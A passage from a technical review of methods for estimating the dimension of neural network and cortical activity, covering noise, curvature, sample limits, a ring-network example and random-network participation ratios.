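2. Check each neighbourhood for curvature. In a flat patch the average position of the points lies among the points, but in a strongly bent one it lies in the empty space beside them. The measure $\delta$ is the distance from the average position to the closest point, divided by the average distance between nearest neighbours in the patch. Discard the estimate if $\delta$ exceeds 2.
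3. Check the fit. Find the neighbourhood size with the smallest fitting errors, take the 99th percentile of the errors at that size, and discard every estimate whose error is larger.
4. Collect the surviving estimates in a histogram. Its highest peak is the estimate, and the 10th and 90th percentiles give a range.

On the Swiss roll, a neighbourhood of 500 points was nearly flat, with $\delta$ = 0.9 and an estimated dimension of 2.04. A neighbourhood of 4,000 points wrapped around the roll, which raised $\delta$ to about 15 and the estimate to 2.65. lFCI gave an estimate of 2.04 (range 1.98 to 2.11) after such neighbourhoods were removed.

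Erba and colleagues had already tried a local version but had no systematic way to choose among the estimates. They plotted the estimate against the size of the neighbourhood and looked for a plateau. A centre on the outer part of the roll gave a plateau at 2, but one in the tightly wound middle gave too high a value at every size, because 2,000 points were too few to fill a patch small enough to be flat. They suggested taking the lowest plateau. The histogram in lFCI is less sensitive to any single centre, but the method still needs most of the manifold to be smooth on the scale of the neighbourhoods.

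### Noise below the scale of the manifold

Small neighbourhoods avoid the effects of curvature but expose the estimate to noise. Suppose 50,000 points lie on a square sheet with sides of length 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.001 along each of 20 directions perpendicular to the sheet. The noise alone separates two points by about 0.006, while nearest neighbours on the clean sheet are typically only about 0.002 apart. The nearest neighbours in the noisy data therefore differ mainly in their noise, and Two-NN returns an estimate much closer to the dimension of the noise than to 2. Collecting more data makes this worse, because it brings neighbours on the sheet closer together.

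Discarding data reduces the effect of noise because the remaining neighbours are farther apart. With 500 points left, neighbours on the sheet are about 0.022 apart and the noise hardly matters. Facco and colleagues use this in a procedure called decimation. They split the data at random into smaller sets, estimate the dimension of each and average the estimates. They repeat this for several set sizes and look for a plateau, a range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant. On a noisy plane of 50,000 points, they found a plateau at a dimension of 2 with around 1,000 points per set. The estimate rose above 2 for larger sets and fell towards 1 for very small ones. A noisy Swiss roll gave almost the same pattern, with plateaus at 100 to 500 points per set, depending on the noise.

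The effect on a recurrent network can be large. For one network that Fadanni and colleagues trained to respond in the direction of a stimulus, the Two-NN estimate was 7.03 on the full data and 2.05 after decimation.

The estimate may have no plateau if the noise is as wide as the manifold's bends, because noise or curvature then affects it at every distance. For simulated configurations of a small RNA molecule, Facco and colleagues' estimate was roughly 9 and still rising slowly when they ran out of data. Decimation also reduces the number of points when many are needed, so it suits manifolds of two or three dimensions far better than manifolds of ten.

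Altan and colleagues tested the effect of noise on synthetic recordings with six latent signals and an exponential nonlinearity. Noise with 1 percent of the signal's power made the maximum-likelihood and Two-NN estimates about 200 percent too high, or roughly 18 instead of 6. They then tried denoising the data before estimating, using two autoencoders, which are networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. Each autoencoder received half of the 96 channels, and training pushed the two compressed versions to agree. Both halves contain the same latent signals but independent noise, so agreement favours the signals. Denoising reduced the error considerably, but at 20 percent noise the estimates were still about twice the true value.

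FCI tolerates small noise better because it doesn't depend on the smallest distances. Erba and colleagues placed a 40-dimensional unit cube in a 60-dimensional space and added noise in all 60 directions. The estimate stayed at 40 up to a noise level of about 0.1 per direction, then jumped to 60 at about 0.2. lFCI tolerates noise in the same way only when its neighbourhoods are wider than the noise.

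### Running out of points

The opposite problem is that small neighbourhoods in a high-dimensional cloud are empty. For 30,000 points spread evenly through a ball, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically at about 0.6 percent of the radius in two dimensions and about 60 percent in twenty. A neighbourhood large enough to contain other points then takes in much of the cloud and extends past its edges, where there are no points to count. The count therefore grows more slowly than $r^D$, and the estimate comes out too low.

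Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, turned this into a limit for the correlation dimension. There are about $P^2/2$ pairs of points, and the share of them closer than $r$ is roughly $(r/r_0)^D$, where $r_0$ is the diameter of the cloud. At least one pair has to be that close for there to be anything to measure, which up to a small correction requires

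$$D < \frac{2\log P}{\log (r_0/r)}$$

The slope reflects small-scale geometry only if it is measured at distances well below the diameter. If a tenth of the diameter is small enough, the limit becomes $D < 2\log_{10}P$. With 1,000 points one can't find a dimension above 6, and with 30,000 the limit is about 9. Finding a dimension of 20 would take ten billion points.

Some methods that use neighbours can exceed this limit. Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension of a 14-dimensional cube as 13.91 from only 2,500 points, although the formula gives a ceiling of 6.8. But they had joined opposite faces of the cube, so a point leaving on one side re-entered on the other. This gave the cloud no edges and a perfectly even density. Under those conditions the Pareto law holds even for distant neighbours, but network activity meets neither condition.

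Researchers disagree about how much of the underestimate comes from edges. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* attributes the levelling-off of a neighbour-based estimator on ordinary cubes, again with 2,500 points, to both the edges and the finite sample. Levina and Bickel found edges a minor cause compared with sample size. They also doubted that the error could be fixed by measuring it on cubes of known dimension and correcting for it, because it depends on how the points are distributed as well as on their number. A correction learned on cubes may therefore be wrong for a cloud of another shape. The later paper uses this kind of correction, and its corrected estimates on such cubes are right on average up to 80 dimensions. Levina and Bickel's objection still seems right for network activity, whose distribution nobody knows in advance.

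The estimators need only modest amounts of data when the dimension is low. For six latent signals, Altan and colleagues needed about 600 samples for the maximum-likelihood estimator. With the exponential nonlinearity, Two-NN needed more than twice as many samples, and both estimators needed more than 50 channels.

### Uneven density

The states of a trained network are rarely spread evenly. Activity may stay near a resting point for most of a trial, move away quickly when a stimulus arrives, and slow down again as it settles on a response. Sampling this activity at equal time steps gives dense clusters of points joined by sparse trails.

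The maximum-likelihood estimator assumes constant density out to the $K$-th neighbour. It gave 3.34 for the direction-response network above, although two variables, an angle and the time within the trial, should be enough to label the states. Fadanni and colleagues suspect that uneven density is the cause. The main argument for Two-NN is that it assumes constant density only out to the second neighbour. FCI doesn't require constant density, but it does require points to be spread equally in every direction, which isn't the case in a neighbourhood that includes both a clump and a trail. The fit check in lFCI is meant to catch such cases.

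Neighbour methods handle unequal variances across units better than linear methods do. In Altan and colleagues' test with randomly rescaled channels, the maximum-likelihood and Two-NN estimates stayed accurate. Rescaling the axes stretches a small patch of the data but does not change the power of the radius at which its volume grows, so these estimates depend much less on the arbitrary scale of each unit than the participation ratio does.

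### A benchmark with known answers

Fadanni and colleagues reran Altan and colleagues' synthetic recordings with 3 to 40 latent signals, once with the linear mixing alone and once with the exponential function added. Their tables give the following estimates. The numbers in parentheses come from lFCI without the fit check.

| Embedding | True dimension | Parallel analysis | Maximum likelihood | Two-NN | lFCI |
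|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 3.00 | 3.04 | 2.99 | 2.70 |
| Linear | 6 | 6.00 | 5.94 | 5.88 | 5.51 |
| Linear | 10 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 8.77 | 8.81 |
| Linear | 20 | 20.00 | 9.70 | 10.40 | 16.72 |
| Linear | 40 | 29.33 | 5.66 | 6.54 | 29.33 |
| Exponential | 3 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.02 | 2.70 (2.13) |
| Exponential | 6 | 10.67 | 6.10 | 6.04 | 5.51 (5.77) |
| Exponential | 10 | 23.67 | 8.65 | 8.69 | 9.31 (11.20) |
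| Exponential | 20 | 26.00 | 11.58 | 11.52 | 16.22 (22.51) |
| Exponential | 40 | 29.33 | 13.20 | 13.24 | 17.42 (48.72) |

Up to six dimensions, the two neighbour methods are accurate for both embeddings, and lFCI's estimates are slightly low. Parallel analysis is exact on the linear data, but its estimate is already much too high for six exponential signals. From twenty dimensions on, the neighbour methods are badly wrong, and lFCI is better but still inaccurate.

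The most worrying entries are the linear ones for maximum likelihood, which gives 5.94 for 6 latent signals and 5.66 for 40. An estimate of about 6 therefore doesn't show that the dimension is 6. Altan and colleagues suggest compressing the data nonlinearly to the estimated number of dimensions and measuring how much of the variance remains. If much of it is lost, the true dimension may be higher.

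The errors of lFCI on the linear data come from latent signals with a variance below 0.01, which no method can easily tell from noise. When Fadanni and colleagues gave all signals equal variance, lFCI recovered the true dimension throughout. The exponential data are harder because they form a dense core with a sparse periphery, and local estimates are near the true dimension in the core but much lower outside it. For 40 signals, the fit check discards the large neighbourhoods that would have given a high value, so the estimate is 17.42 with the check and 48.72 without it. Someone who didn't know the true dimension would have no good reason to prefer either estimate.

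Fadanni and colleagues write that their method's ranges include the true dimension, but in their own table six of the ten do not, including all five for the linear data. For example, the range for 20 linear signals is 16.45 to 17.06. The range reflects how closely the estimates from different neighbourhoods agree, and those estimates can all be wrong together. The text also describes lFCI as accurate for 20 exponential signals, with an estimate of 20.7, but the table lists 16.22.

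They then applied lFCI to the responses of about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex to 2,800 natural images. It estimated a dimension of 215 for one presentation of the images and 189 for the other, while Two-NN gave about 55 and 30, and the participation ratio was about 140. The curvature measure $\delta$ stayed below 1 at every neighbourhood size, so they concluded that the manifold is flat as well as high-dimensional. The high estimate is plausible, but $\delta$ is weak evidence of flatness here. Its denominator is the distance between nearest neighbours, which in a sparse high-dimensional cloud is about as large as the cloud itself. A sphere in 100 dimensions is curved everywhere, yet 2,800 points scattered over it would have a $\delta$ of about 0.9, as would many manifolds so crumpled that neighbouring samples are nearly perpendicular.

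Most of the lFCI estimates for recurrent networks on simple tasks fall between 2 and 4. In that range, the benchmark suggests that the number of points and the curvature are unlikely to cause serious errors. It provides little evidence about noise, because the rerun data had none added. It also barely tests dependence in time, because Altan and colleagues drew the samples at random and smoothed them only slightly.

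### Neighbours that are only successive moments

The nearest neighbour of a hidden state is often the state one step earlier or later. Such a pair is close because little time has passed, so its distance is not evidence about the shape of the manifold. If most close pairs are of this kind, the correlation dimension at short distances is 1, the dimension of a single smooth path.

Two-NN errs in the other direction and overestimates the dimension. Suppose a network with $\alpha$ = 0.2 relaxes towards a fixed state along a straight line, so that each step is 80 percent as long as the one before. The path has a dimension of 1. Each point's nearest neighbour is the next point, and its second nearest is the previous one, which is 1.25 times as far away. Because this ratio is the same at every point, Two-NN estimates the dimension at between 3 and 4.5, depending on the fitting method. As the steps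 become more equal in length, the ratios approach 1 and the estimate grows without limit.

The physicist James Theiler's remedy is to count only pairs of states more than $W$ time steps apart ($|i-j| > W$). *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* (Provenzale, Smith and colleagues, 1992) chooses $W$ by plotting the distance between two states against the time between them. The distance grows with time at first, and $W$ should be long enough to exclude that period. For Two-NN, the same rule means searching for both neighbours among states more than $W$ steps away.

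When trials are pooled, one can exclude all pairs of points from the same trial, as for the participation ratio. With 200 trials of 150 steps, this removes only 0.5 percent of the pairs, but these include many of the closest ones, on which small-distance estimates depend. Fadanni and colleagues do not list such an exclusion among the steps for lFCI. Neighbourhoods of a hundred or more points probably include states from many trials, so lFCI is likely to be affected only slightly. Two-NN is much more vulnerable to same-trial pairs because it uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point.

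Dependence in time also lowers Eckmann and Ruelle's limit. If the activity barely changes within a trial, 200 trials count as only 200 points, and the limit falls from about 9 to 4.6.

### Slow noise with a finite dimension

In the 1980s many researchers took a small, stable correlation dimension as evidence that a few variables governed a system. Provenzale and Osborne (1989), in *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra*, produced a counterexample from pure noise. They added up cosines of many frequencies with random phases and gave the slow ones more power than the fast ones, in proportion to $1/f^{a}$ at frequency $f$. Engineers call noise with such an uneven spectrum coloured. No small set of variables lies behind it, so the estimate ought to keep rising as one adds coordinates. Instead it settled at

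$$D = \frac{2}{a-1} \qquad \text{for } 1 < a < 3$$

This is 4 for $a$ = 1.5 and 2 for $a$ = 2, which gives the spectrum of an ordinary random walk. Making the series longer didn't help.

Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, explains the result using a path that never returns to a region it has left. After $T$ steps a random walk has typically moved a distance proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so it spends a number of steps proportional to $r^2$ within distance $r$ of any point on its path. In three or more dimensions it may never return there. If it doesn't, all the points within $r$ come from one visit, their number grows as $r^2$, and the estimated dimension is 2. The estimate measures how crinkled the path is. The argument applies to the activities of many units as well as to a single measured signal.

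An exclusion window would have exposed the problem. Pure noise of this kind stays correlated over the whole series, so a window of the right length removes every pair and leaves no estimate, which Theiler regards as the correct outcome.

Noise whose correlations eventually die out can still give a misleadingly low dimension estimate. Provenzale and colleagues simulated two such processes for 4,000 steps, about 15 times as long as their correlations lasted, and got a dimension of about 2.5 for both. The estimate rises slowly with more data. Small-scale noise also makes estimates rise with more data, but thinning separates the two cases. Doubling the length of a recording and then discarding half the points keeps their spacing about the same, so an estimate that still rises suggests slow drift.

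Theiler also recommends running the estimator on surrogate data with the same spectrum and random phases. If five or ten surrogates give the same dimension as the recording, the estimate is no evidence of low-dimensional dynamics. A misleading estimate is most likely with one long run of a network whose activity is slow or chaotic. Many short trials from the same starting state bring the network back to the same regions, and excluding pairs from the same trial leaves only neighbours that are genuine returns to a region.

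## How a few latent variables can spread over many linear dimensions

A count of linear dimensions can far exceed the number of latent variables, even with no noise and unlimited data. Schmutz and colleagues showed this with a network simple enough for exact calculation, so one can compare every measure of dimension with a known answer.

### A network that turns in a circle

Each of the $N$ units has a fixed random position $\theta_i$ on a ring, and its pre-activation $x_i$ follows

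$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\phi(x_j), \qquad W_{ij} = J\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j-\Delta)$$

The activation function $\phi$ is a step function, equal to 1 if $x$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The network receives no input and has no noise. Because of the shift $\Delta$, each unit most strongly excites units a little further round the ring, which keeps the active region moving.

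The weight $W_{ij}$ is $J$ times the sum of two products, $\cos\theta_i\cos(\theta_j+\Delta)$ and $\sin\theta_i\sin(\theta_j+\Delta)$. The weight matrix therefore has rank 2, which means that the units can only ever receive a mixture of two patterns, $\cos\theta_i$ and $\sin\theta_i$. Anything else in the pre-activations decays, leaving $x_i = \kappa_1\cos\theta_i + \kappa_2\sin\theta_i$. Two numbers now describe the whole network. Schmutz and colleagues set $J = \pi\sqrt{2}$ and $\Delta = \pi/4$ and let $N$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is the length of the vector $(\kappa_1,\kappa_2)$ and $\vartheta$ its angle, their equations become

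$$\dot\rho = 1-\rho, \qquad \dot\vartheta = 1/\rho$$

The length settles at 1, and the angle then advances at constant speed. The pre-activations are $\cos(\theta_i-\vartheta)$, which trace a ring in a plane as $\vartheta$ advances. A unit is on when its position is within a quarter turn of $\vartheta$, so half the units are on at any moment.

A simulation with 1,000 units closely matched this theory. The result doesn't require the weights to have rank 2. Schmutz and colleagues added a second cosine to the weights, which raised the rank to 4. In a simulation with 10,000 units, the two new latent variables stayed near zero and the other two still went round a circle.

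### Every measure on one network

During each turn a unit is on for half the time and off for the other half, so its output is a square wave. With $u = \theta_i - \vartheta$, the Fourier series of this wave is

$$\phi(x_i) = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\cos u - \frac{\cos 3u}{3} + \frac{\cos 5u}{5} - \dots\right)$$

The term in $\cos mu$ spreads the states over two perpendicular directions, the patterns $\cos m\theta_i$ and $\sin m\theta_i$ across the units. Its amplitude falls as $1/m$, so its variance falls as $1/m^2$. As shares of the total variance, the eigenvalues are

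$$\lambda_m = \frac{4}{\pi^2 m^2}, \qquad m = 1, 3, 5, \dots \quad \text{(each occurring twice)}$$

Each direction in the first pair holds 40.5 percent of the variance, each in the second holds 4.5 percent, and each in the third holds 1.6 percent. The shares of all the directions sum to 100 percent but never reach zero, so no finite set of directions holds all the variance.

Schmutz and colleagues derive the same eigenvalues from the correlation between two units, which is $1-2\delta/\pi$ for units an angle $\delta$ apart. The participation ratio also follows directly from these correlations. Because all units have the same variance, the ratio in a large network is 1 divided by the average squared correlation. The correlations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their average square is 1/3 and the ratio is exactly 3.

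The table also includes the hidden state, which in the standard update equation is a smoothed copy of the post-activations. The ring network written in that form has the same latent dynamics and turns by one radian per time constant, so smoothing divides the variance of the $m$-th wave by $1+m^2$. This removes most of the tail.

| Measure | Pre-activations | Post-activations | Smoothed post-activations |
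|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 80% of the variance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Components for 90% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Components for 95% | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Components for 99% | 2 | 41 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Neighbour-based estimate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Angles needed to label a state | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two researchers could therefore study this network correctly and report dimensions of 2 and 41. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether neural activity is low-dimensional. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, point out that most earlier models of latent dynamics make the activity a linear function of the latent variables, so the manifold is flat by construction. Recordings, however, measure something closer to the output of each neuron's nonlinearity. Perich argues in The Transmitter that the older low-dimensional findings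 and the newer high-dimensional ones from mice probably don't conflict, and the ring network shows one way both can be right.

High linear dimension does not guarantee a flexible readout. In the exact network, a readout neuron cannot use this activity to represent arbitrary periodic functions, although Schmutz and colleagues write that it could. Opposite angles switch on opposite halves of the units, so a weighted sum at any angle plus the same sum at the opposite angle always equals the total of the weights. The readout therefore cannot separate north and south from east and west, which the warped ring allowed with only three linear dimensions. That separation needs a term in $\cos 2\theta$, and the square waves contain only terms with odd $m$. Moving the units' threshold slightly away from zero would add the even terms.

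### Why the neighbours suggest a surface

When the angle moves by $\delta$, the units in an arc of length $\delta$ switch on at the front of the active region and those in an equal arc switch off at the back. Together they make up a fraction $\delta/\pi$ of all units, and each adds 1 to the squared distance between the two states:

$$\lVert \mathbf{r}(\vartheta+\delta)-\mathbf{r}(\vartheta)\rVert^2 = \frac{N\delta}{\pi}, \qquad 0\le\delta\le\pi$$

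The distance is thus proportional to the square root of the angle. The share of states within distance $r$ of a given state is $r^2/N$ for every $r$ up to the largest possible distance, $\sqrt{N}$. The correlation dimension is the exponent, 2. For randomly sampled angles, Two-NN also gives 2, because taking square roots halves the logarithm of every distance ratio, which doubles the estimate from 1 to 2.

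Both methods fail here because no piece of the curve is nearly flat. Two successive small turns flip different units, so they move the state in perpendicular directions, however small the turns are. Excluding pairs of states that are close in time shows that the same value is misleading for a random walk, but it doesn't help with this network, because the network passes through the same states on every lap and the distances between laps follow the same formula.

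In a finite network the scaling stops at small distances. Each unit switches twice per lap, so $N$ units have at most $2N$ different states, and the squared distance between two states is the number of units that differ. For 1,000 units the slope is about 2 for distances between 1 and 32, and states less than 1 apart are identical. In a sample of 30,000 moments from this network, about 15 would share each state on average, so most nearest neighbours would be at distance zero and Two-NN would fail. With 100 samples, the nearest neighbour differs in about ten units on average, and the estimate can be near 2.

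The post-activations of the finite step network strictly have intrinsic dimension zero, because a finite set of isolated points needs no continuous variable to label it. The step function causes this because it sends many different pre-activations to the same output and jumps between its two values. A continuous one-to-one function such as tanh does neither, so different angles give different states, nearby angles give nearby states, and the angle labels every state at any network size. In the limit of infinitely many units, the gaps between the step network's states also close, so Schmutz and colleagues can give its intrinsic dimension as 1.

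A steep continuous function can still lead to a wrong dimension estimate. Suppose each unit turns on gradually while $\vartheta$ moves through a small angle $w$. The distance between two states grows in proportion to the angle between them when that angle is much smaller than $w$, and as its square root when the angle is larger. Neighbour-based estimates would be near 1 with very dense sampling and near 2 with sparser sampling. Both values would look stable over a range of sample sizes, so a plateau alone does not prove that an estimate is correct.

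### The spectrum does not determine the number of latent variables

If the ring network's eigenvalues always fell as $1/n^2$ for two latent variables, one could read the number of latent variables off the tail of the spectrum. Schmutz and colleagues studied a more general case to see whether this works. They drew $d$ latent variables evenly from the surface of a sphere, so the pre-activations span $d$ straight directions and have an intrinsic dimension of $d-1$. Each unit takes a random weighted sum of the latent variables and applies the function

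$$\phi(x) = \left[\max(0,\,x+c)\right]^p$$

For $p=0$ this is a step, for $p=1$ it is the common rectified linear function (ReLU), and for larger $p$ it bends more smoothly. They conjecture that the $n$-th eigenvalue falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ with

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{2p+1}{d-1}$$

The intuition comes from Fourier analysis. A sharp edge needs many high-frequency waves, so the spectra of smoother functions fall faster. With more latent variables, there are more distinct waves at each frequency, so the spectrum falls more slowly. Schmutz and colleagues extrapolated the formula from existing mathematical results for $p=0$ and $p=1$ with $c=0$. They tested it on 20,000 units and 10,000 states for two, three and four latent variables and values of $p$ between 0 and 2. The measured exponents agreed with the formula apart from small deviations, which they attributed to finite size. In a test with two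 latent variables and a step function, changing $c$ did not change the exponent.

The formula gives the same exponent, $\alpha = 2$, for two latent variables with a step, four latent variables with a ReLU, and six latent variables with a squared ReLU, so the exponent alone can't distinguish these cases.

Even knowing the activation function may not help much in estimating the number of latent variables when the exponent is close to 1. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that the variance of the $n$-th principal component fell roughly as $1/n$ when mice viewed natural images. The pattern persisted after the experimenters removed the images' own power-law spectrum. Schmutz and colleagues cite the exponent as 1.04. For ReLU units, this would mean 76 latent variables, while 1.10 would mean 31, so an error of a few hundredths can change the estimate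 by more than a factor of two. The recordings also may not follow a single power law. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* fits them better with two exponents, and the variance of later components falls off faster than the earlier work suggested.

### Narrow tuning, combined variables and more neurons

The ring network's tail is long but weak. Of the 41 components that hold 99 percent of its variance, the last 39 hold only about 18 percent, which is why the participation ratio is just 3. Narrow tuning can spread the variance much more evenly, without any sharp edges. De and Chaudhuri analyse units that each respond most to a preferred angle, with a response that falls off as a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$, measured as a fraction of the full circle. The number of components needed for 95 percent of the variance is

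$$L_{0.95} \approx \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}\,\pi\,\sigma} \approx \frac{0.44}{\sigma}$$

This is about 9 for a tuning width of 18 degrees and 44 for a width of 3.6 degrees, although one angle labels every state in both cases. The participation ratio is also high for the narrower tuning, at about 39.

The number of linear dimensions can multiply when there are several latent variables. Suppose each unit's response is the product of its responses to the separate variables, as when attention scales a neuron's response to a stimulus. The combined eigenvalues are then all the products formed by taking one eigenvalue from each variable. If each variable alone needs five directions, three such variables together need roughly 125. De and Chaudhuri proved that the number of linear dimensions grows exponentially with the number of latent variables. This growth comes from the multiplication described above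 and, for Gaussian tuning, from similar growth in the number of waves. For eight variables with broad Gaussian tuning, capturing 95 percent of the variance takes more than 600,000 components.

A network of 256 units can't have that many linear dimensions. The count grows with the number of units until it reaches its full value. A low count in a trained network is therefore informative about its code. For example, if a 256-unit network stores three variables and has a participation ratio of 4, its units can't all be narrowly tuned to combinations of those variables.

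Dinc and colleagues simulated this growth. They took points on a sphere and set each unit's activity to the sine of a random weighted sum of the coordinates. With 50 latent dimensions and no noise, the linear dimension was still rising at 10,000 units. With larger weights or a different nonlinearity, the same thing happened with only five to ten latent dimensions.

A principal component can have almost no linear correlation with the latent variables and still be determined by them. Dinc and colleagues showed this in a simulation with a ten-dimensional sphere. Only the first ten principal components correlated appreciably with the latent variables, and the others held about half the variance, although the latent variables determined all of it. An earlier recording of up to a million neurons had found the same pattern, with about half the variance in directions uncorrelated with the animal's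 behaviour. The simulation implies that this lack of correlation doesn't by itself show that the activity reflects many further variables.

They also trained recurrent networks with low-rank weights to sort sequences of numbers. The linear dimension rose with the number of units but not with the rank of the weights. These networks are closer to the ones of interest here, but they provide weaker evidence than the sphere because they were noisy, and independent noise in each unit can also raise the linear dimension as the network grows.

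### Inferring the pre-activation dimension from recordings

The spectrum alone doesn't determine how many latent variables underlie a recording, so Schmutz and colleagues developed the Neural Cross-Encoder (NCE). It randomly splits the recorded neurons into source and target groups. A feedforward network compresses the source neurons' activity into $d$ numbers, and each target neuron's predicted activity is a weighted sum of those numbers passed through the function $\phi$ above, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights and the power $p$.

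Predicting one group from another discards variability that the groups don't share. For responses to stimuli, the source and target activity also come from different presentations of the same stimulus, which removes shared fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus. The output stage has only one layer so that $d$ counts the linear dimensions of the pre-activations. A deeper output stage could undo more of the curvature, which would bring $d$ closer to the intrinsic dimension. On simulated data with two latent variables and ReLU units, the NCE recovered both variables up to shifts and scaling and explained all the variance with $d = 2$, while a linear model needed more dimensions.

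Schmutz and colleagues then imaged about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice viewing moving stripes (drifting gratings) in about 320 directions, 1,866 natural images, or a grey screen. For each condition, they predicted the activity of 1,000 target neurons from that of 500 source neurons and found the smallest $d$ that reached 95 percent of the explainable variance. They define explainable variance as the best score of either model at any $d$. The values are means and standard deviations.

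| Condition | NCE | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 ± 1.2 | 13.9 ± 3.0 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.0 ± 1.0 | 7.5 ± 2.0 |
| Natural images | 93.9 ± 6.0 | 48.0 ± 13.1 |

The gratings give the clearest support for the claim that nonlinear neurons inflate the linear dimension. The experimenters varied a single angle, some of the inferred latent variables resembled its sine and cosine, and the NCE needed fewer than half as many dimensions as the linear model. But the NCE still needed 5.5 dimensions, well above the 2 required for a sine and cosine. Some of the excess may come from neurons that respond equally to opposite directions, which would add $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ to the pre-activations. The pre-activation dimension is also a linear count, so it can exceed the intrinsic dimension.

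The result for spontaneous activity is less convincing. Schmutz and colleagues conclude that nonlinear processing of a few latent variables explains its high dimension. But the linear model needed almost as few dimensions as the NCE, so the activity was hardly high-dimensional by this 95 percent criterion. The nonlinearity may still account for a long tail of weak dimensions, as it does in the ring network, but a test that excludes the last 5 percent can't show this. The latent variables do seem meaningful, since most correlated with the mouse's running speed, in one case with a coefficient of −0.87.

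For natural images, the linear model explained less of the variance, so its lower number doesn't make it the simpler description. The NCE's high number suggests that the pre-activations are high-dimensional, but Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have failed to find a low-dimensional model. A session yields at most a few thousand training examples, and the optimisation can get stuck.

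This difficulty doesn't arise in artificial recurrent networks, because an experimenter can record the pre-activations directly. Computing the participation ratio both before and after the activation function takes little extra work, and a much higher value after it is a sign that the units' nonlinearity has added linear dimensions.

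## Initial weight scale and what training does to it

Even before training, the activity of a recurrent network with random weights usually has a dimension that is a small fraction of the number of units. A low dimension after training is therefore hard to interpret without the value from before training, which depends largely on the gain $g$, the scale of the initial weights.

### A ceiling for random networks

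Clark and colleagues calculated the participation ratio for a standard random network. It has $N$ units with tanh as the activation function, independent random weights, no input and no noise. Activity persists only in the chaotic range, where $g$ is above 1, and there the ratio for large $N$ is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1+\psi/C^2}$$

where $C$ is the variance of a unit and $\psi$ is $N$ times the average squared covariance of two different units. This is the earlier formula for units of equal variance, with the average squared correlation written as $\psi/(NC^2)$. The difficult part of the calculation is finding $\psi$.

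Two units in such a network are correlated because they receive input from the same other units, may be connected directly, and affect each other indirectly through the rest of the network. Each correlation is small, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but each unit has $N-1$ of them, so the sum of their squares stays about the same as the network grows. The participation ratio is therefore a fixed fraction of $N$.

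This fraction rises with $g$ but levels off at 6.02 percent of $N$ for pre-activations and 12.6 percent for post-activations. The dimension of a 256-unit network therefore cannot exceed about 15 before the activation function and 32 after it, however large the initial weights are. The correlations that limit the dimension are weak. At the post-activation limit, the typical correlation between two units is about 0.16 in a network of 256 units and 0.016 in one of 25,600.

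Simulations of 2,500 units agreed closely with the theory. The ratio can exceed the ceiling only if the weights have some structure, and not every kind of structure raises it. When Clark and colleagues made the weight from unit A to unit B resemble the weight from B to A, a strong enough resemblance lowered the ratio at every $g$ they tried.

A participation ratio of 12 in a trained 256-unit network is low compared with 256, but an untrained, strongly chaotic network of that size has about the same ratio.

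### Just above the threshold

For $g$ slightly above 1, both ceilings are irrelevant, and the ratio follows a simple law:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{N} \approx \frac{(g-1)^3}{4.27}$$

At $g$ = 1.1, the participation ratio is 0.023 percent of $N$, or about 23 in a network of 100,000 units. About 1,600 directions in such a network are unstable near the resting state, meaning that a small push along them grows. The ratio is much lower because a few slow directions among them account for most of the variance.

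The law holds for large $N$ and small $g-1$, and networks of ordinary size hardly satisfy both conditions. A participation ratio can't be below 1, but for 256 units the law gives 0.06 at $g$ = 1.1 and stays below 1 up to about $g$ = 1.26. It passes the pre-activation ceiling at $g$ = 1.64, so it must be too high by then. For 256 units, it could be approximately right only in the narrow range between these two values of $g$. In a network this small, activity just above the threshold may settle at a fixed point or into a repeating cycle instead of being chaotic.

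Individual networks can also be far from the large-$N$ average. In *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026) simulated noisy random networks with an activation function that keeps growing for large inputs. They ran each network 200 times, recorded the final pre-activations of each run, and measured the share of the variance along the first principal component. For one nearly linear activation function, at a gain of 3.5, this share ranged from 22 percent to 99.9 percent across five networks of 4,000 units. The highest share means a participation ratio of 1.002 in a network with no task or training. The average share fell from 73 percent at 4,000 units to 26 percent at 12,000, but the five networks still differed widely. This activation function is an extreme case, since tanh levels off, which limits how far activity can grow in one direction. Still,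 it is risky to compare a trained network with one random network or with a formula for infinite $N$. It is safer to compare it with the same network before training, and to repeat this over many random draws of the initial weights.

A low participation ratio also doesn't show where chaos begins. In Mato and colleagues' theory, the ratio for slow fluctuations depends on the gain multiplied by the average slope of the activation function, while chaos depends on how the slopes change over time. Their noisy networks of 4,000 units already had low-dimensional slow activity before they became chaotic. For very slow fluctuations, the participation ratio divided by the number of units $N$ is $(\tau/\tau_{\text{corr}})^4$, where $\tau$ is the time constant of one unit and $\tau_{\text{corr}}$ is the network's own correlation time. If $\tau_{\text{corr}}$ is five times $\tau$, this fraction is 1/625,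 or about 6 dimensions for 4,000 units.

### The dimension of the chaotic attractor

The participation ratio is a linear measure, so the activity of a random network might have a much lower intrinsic dimension than the ratio suggests. Nearest-neighbour methods can't test this in a large network, because by Eckmann and Ruelle's limit, finding a dimension of 100 would take $10^{50}$ points. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, used the network's equations instead of sampled points.

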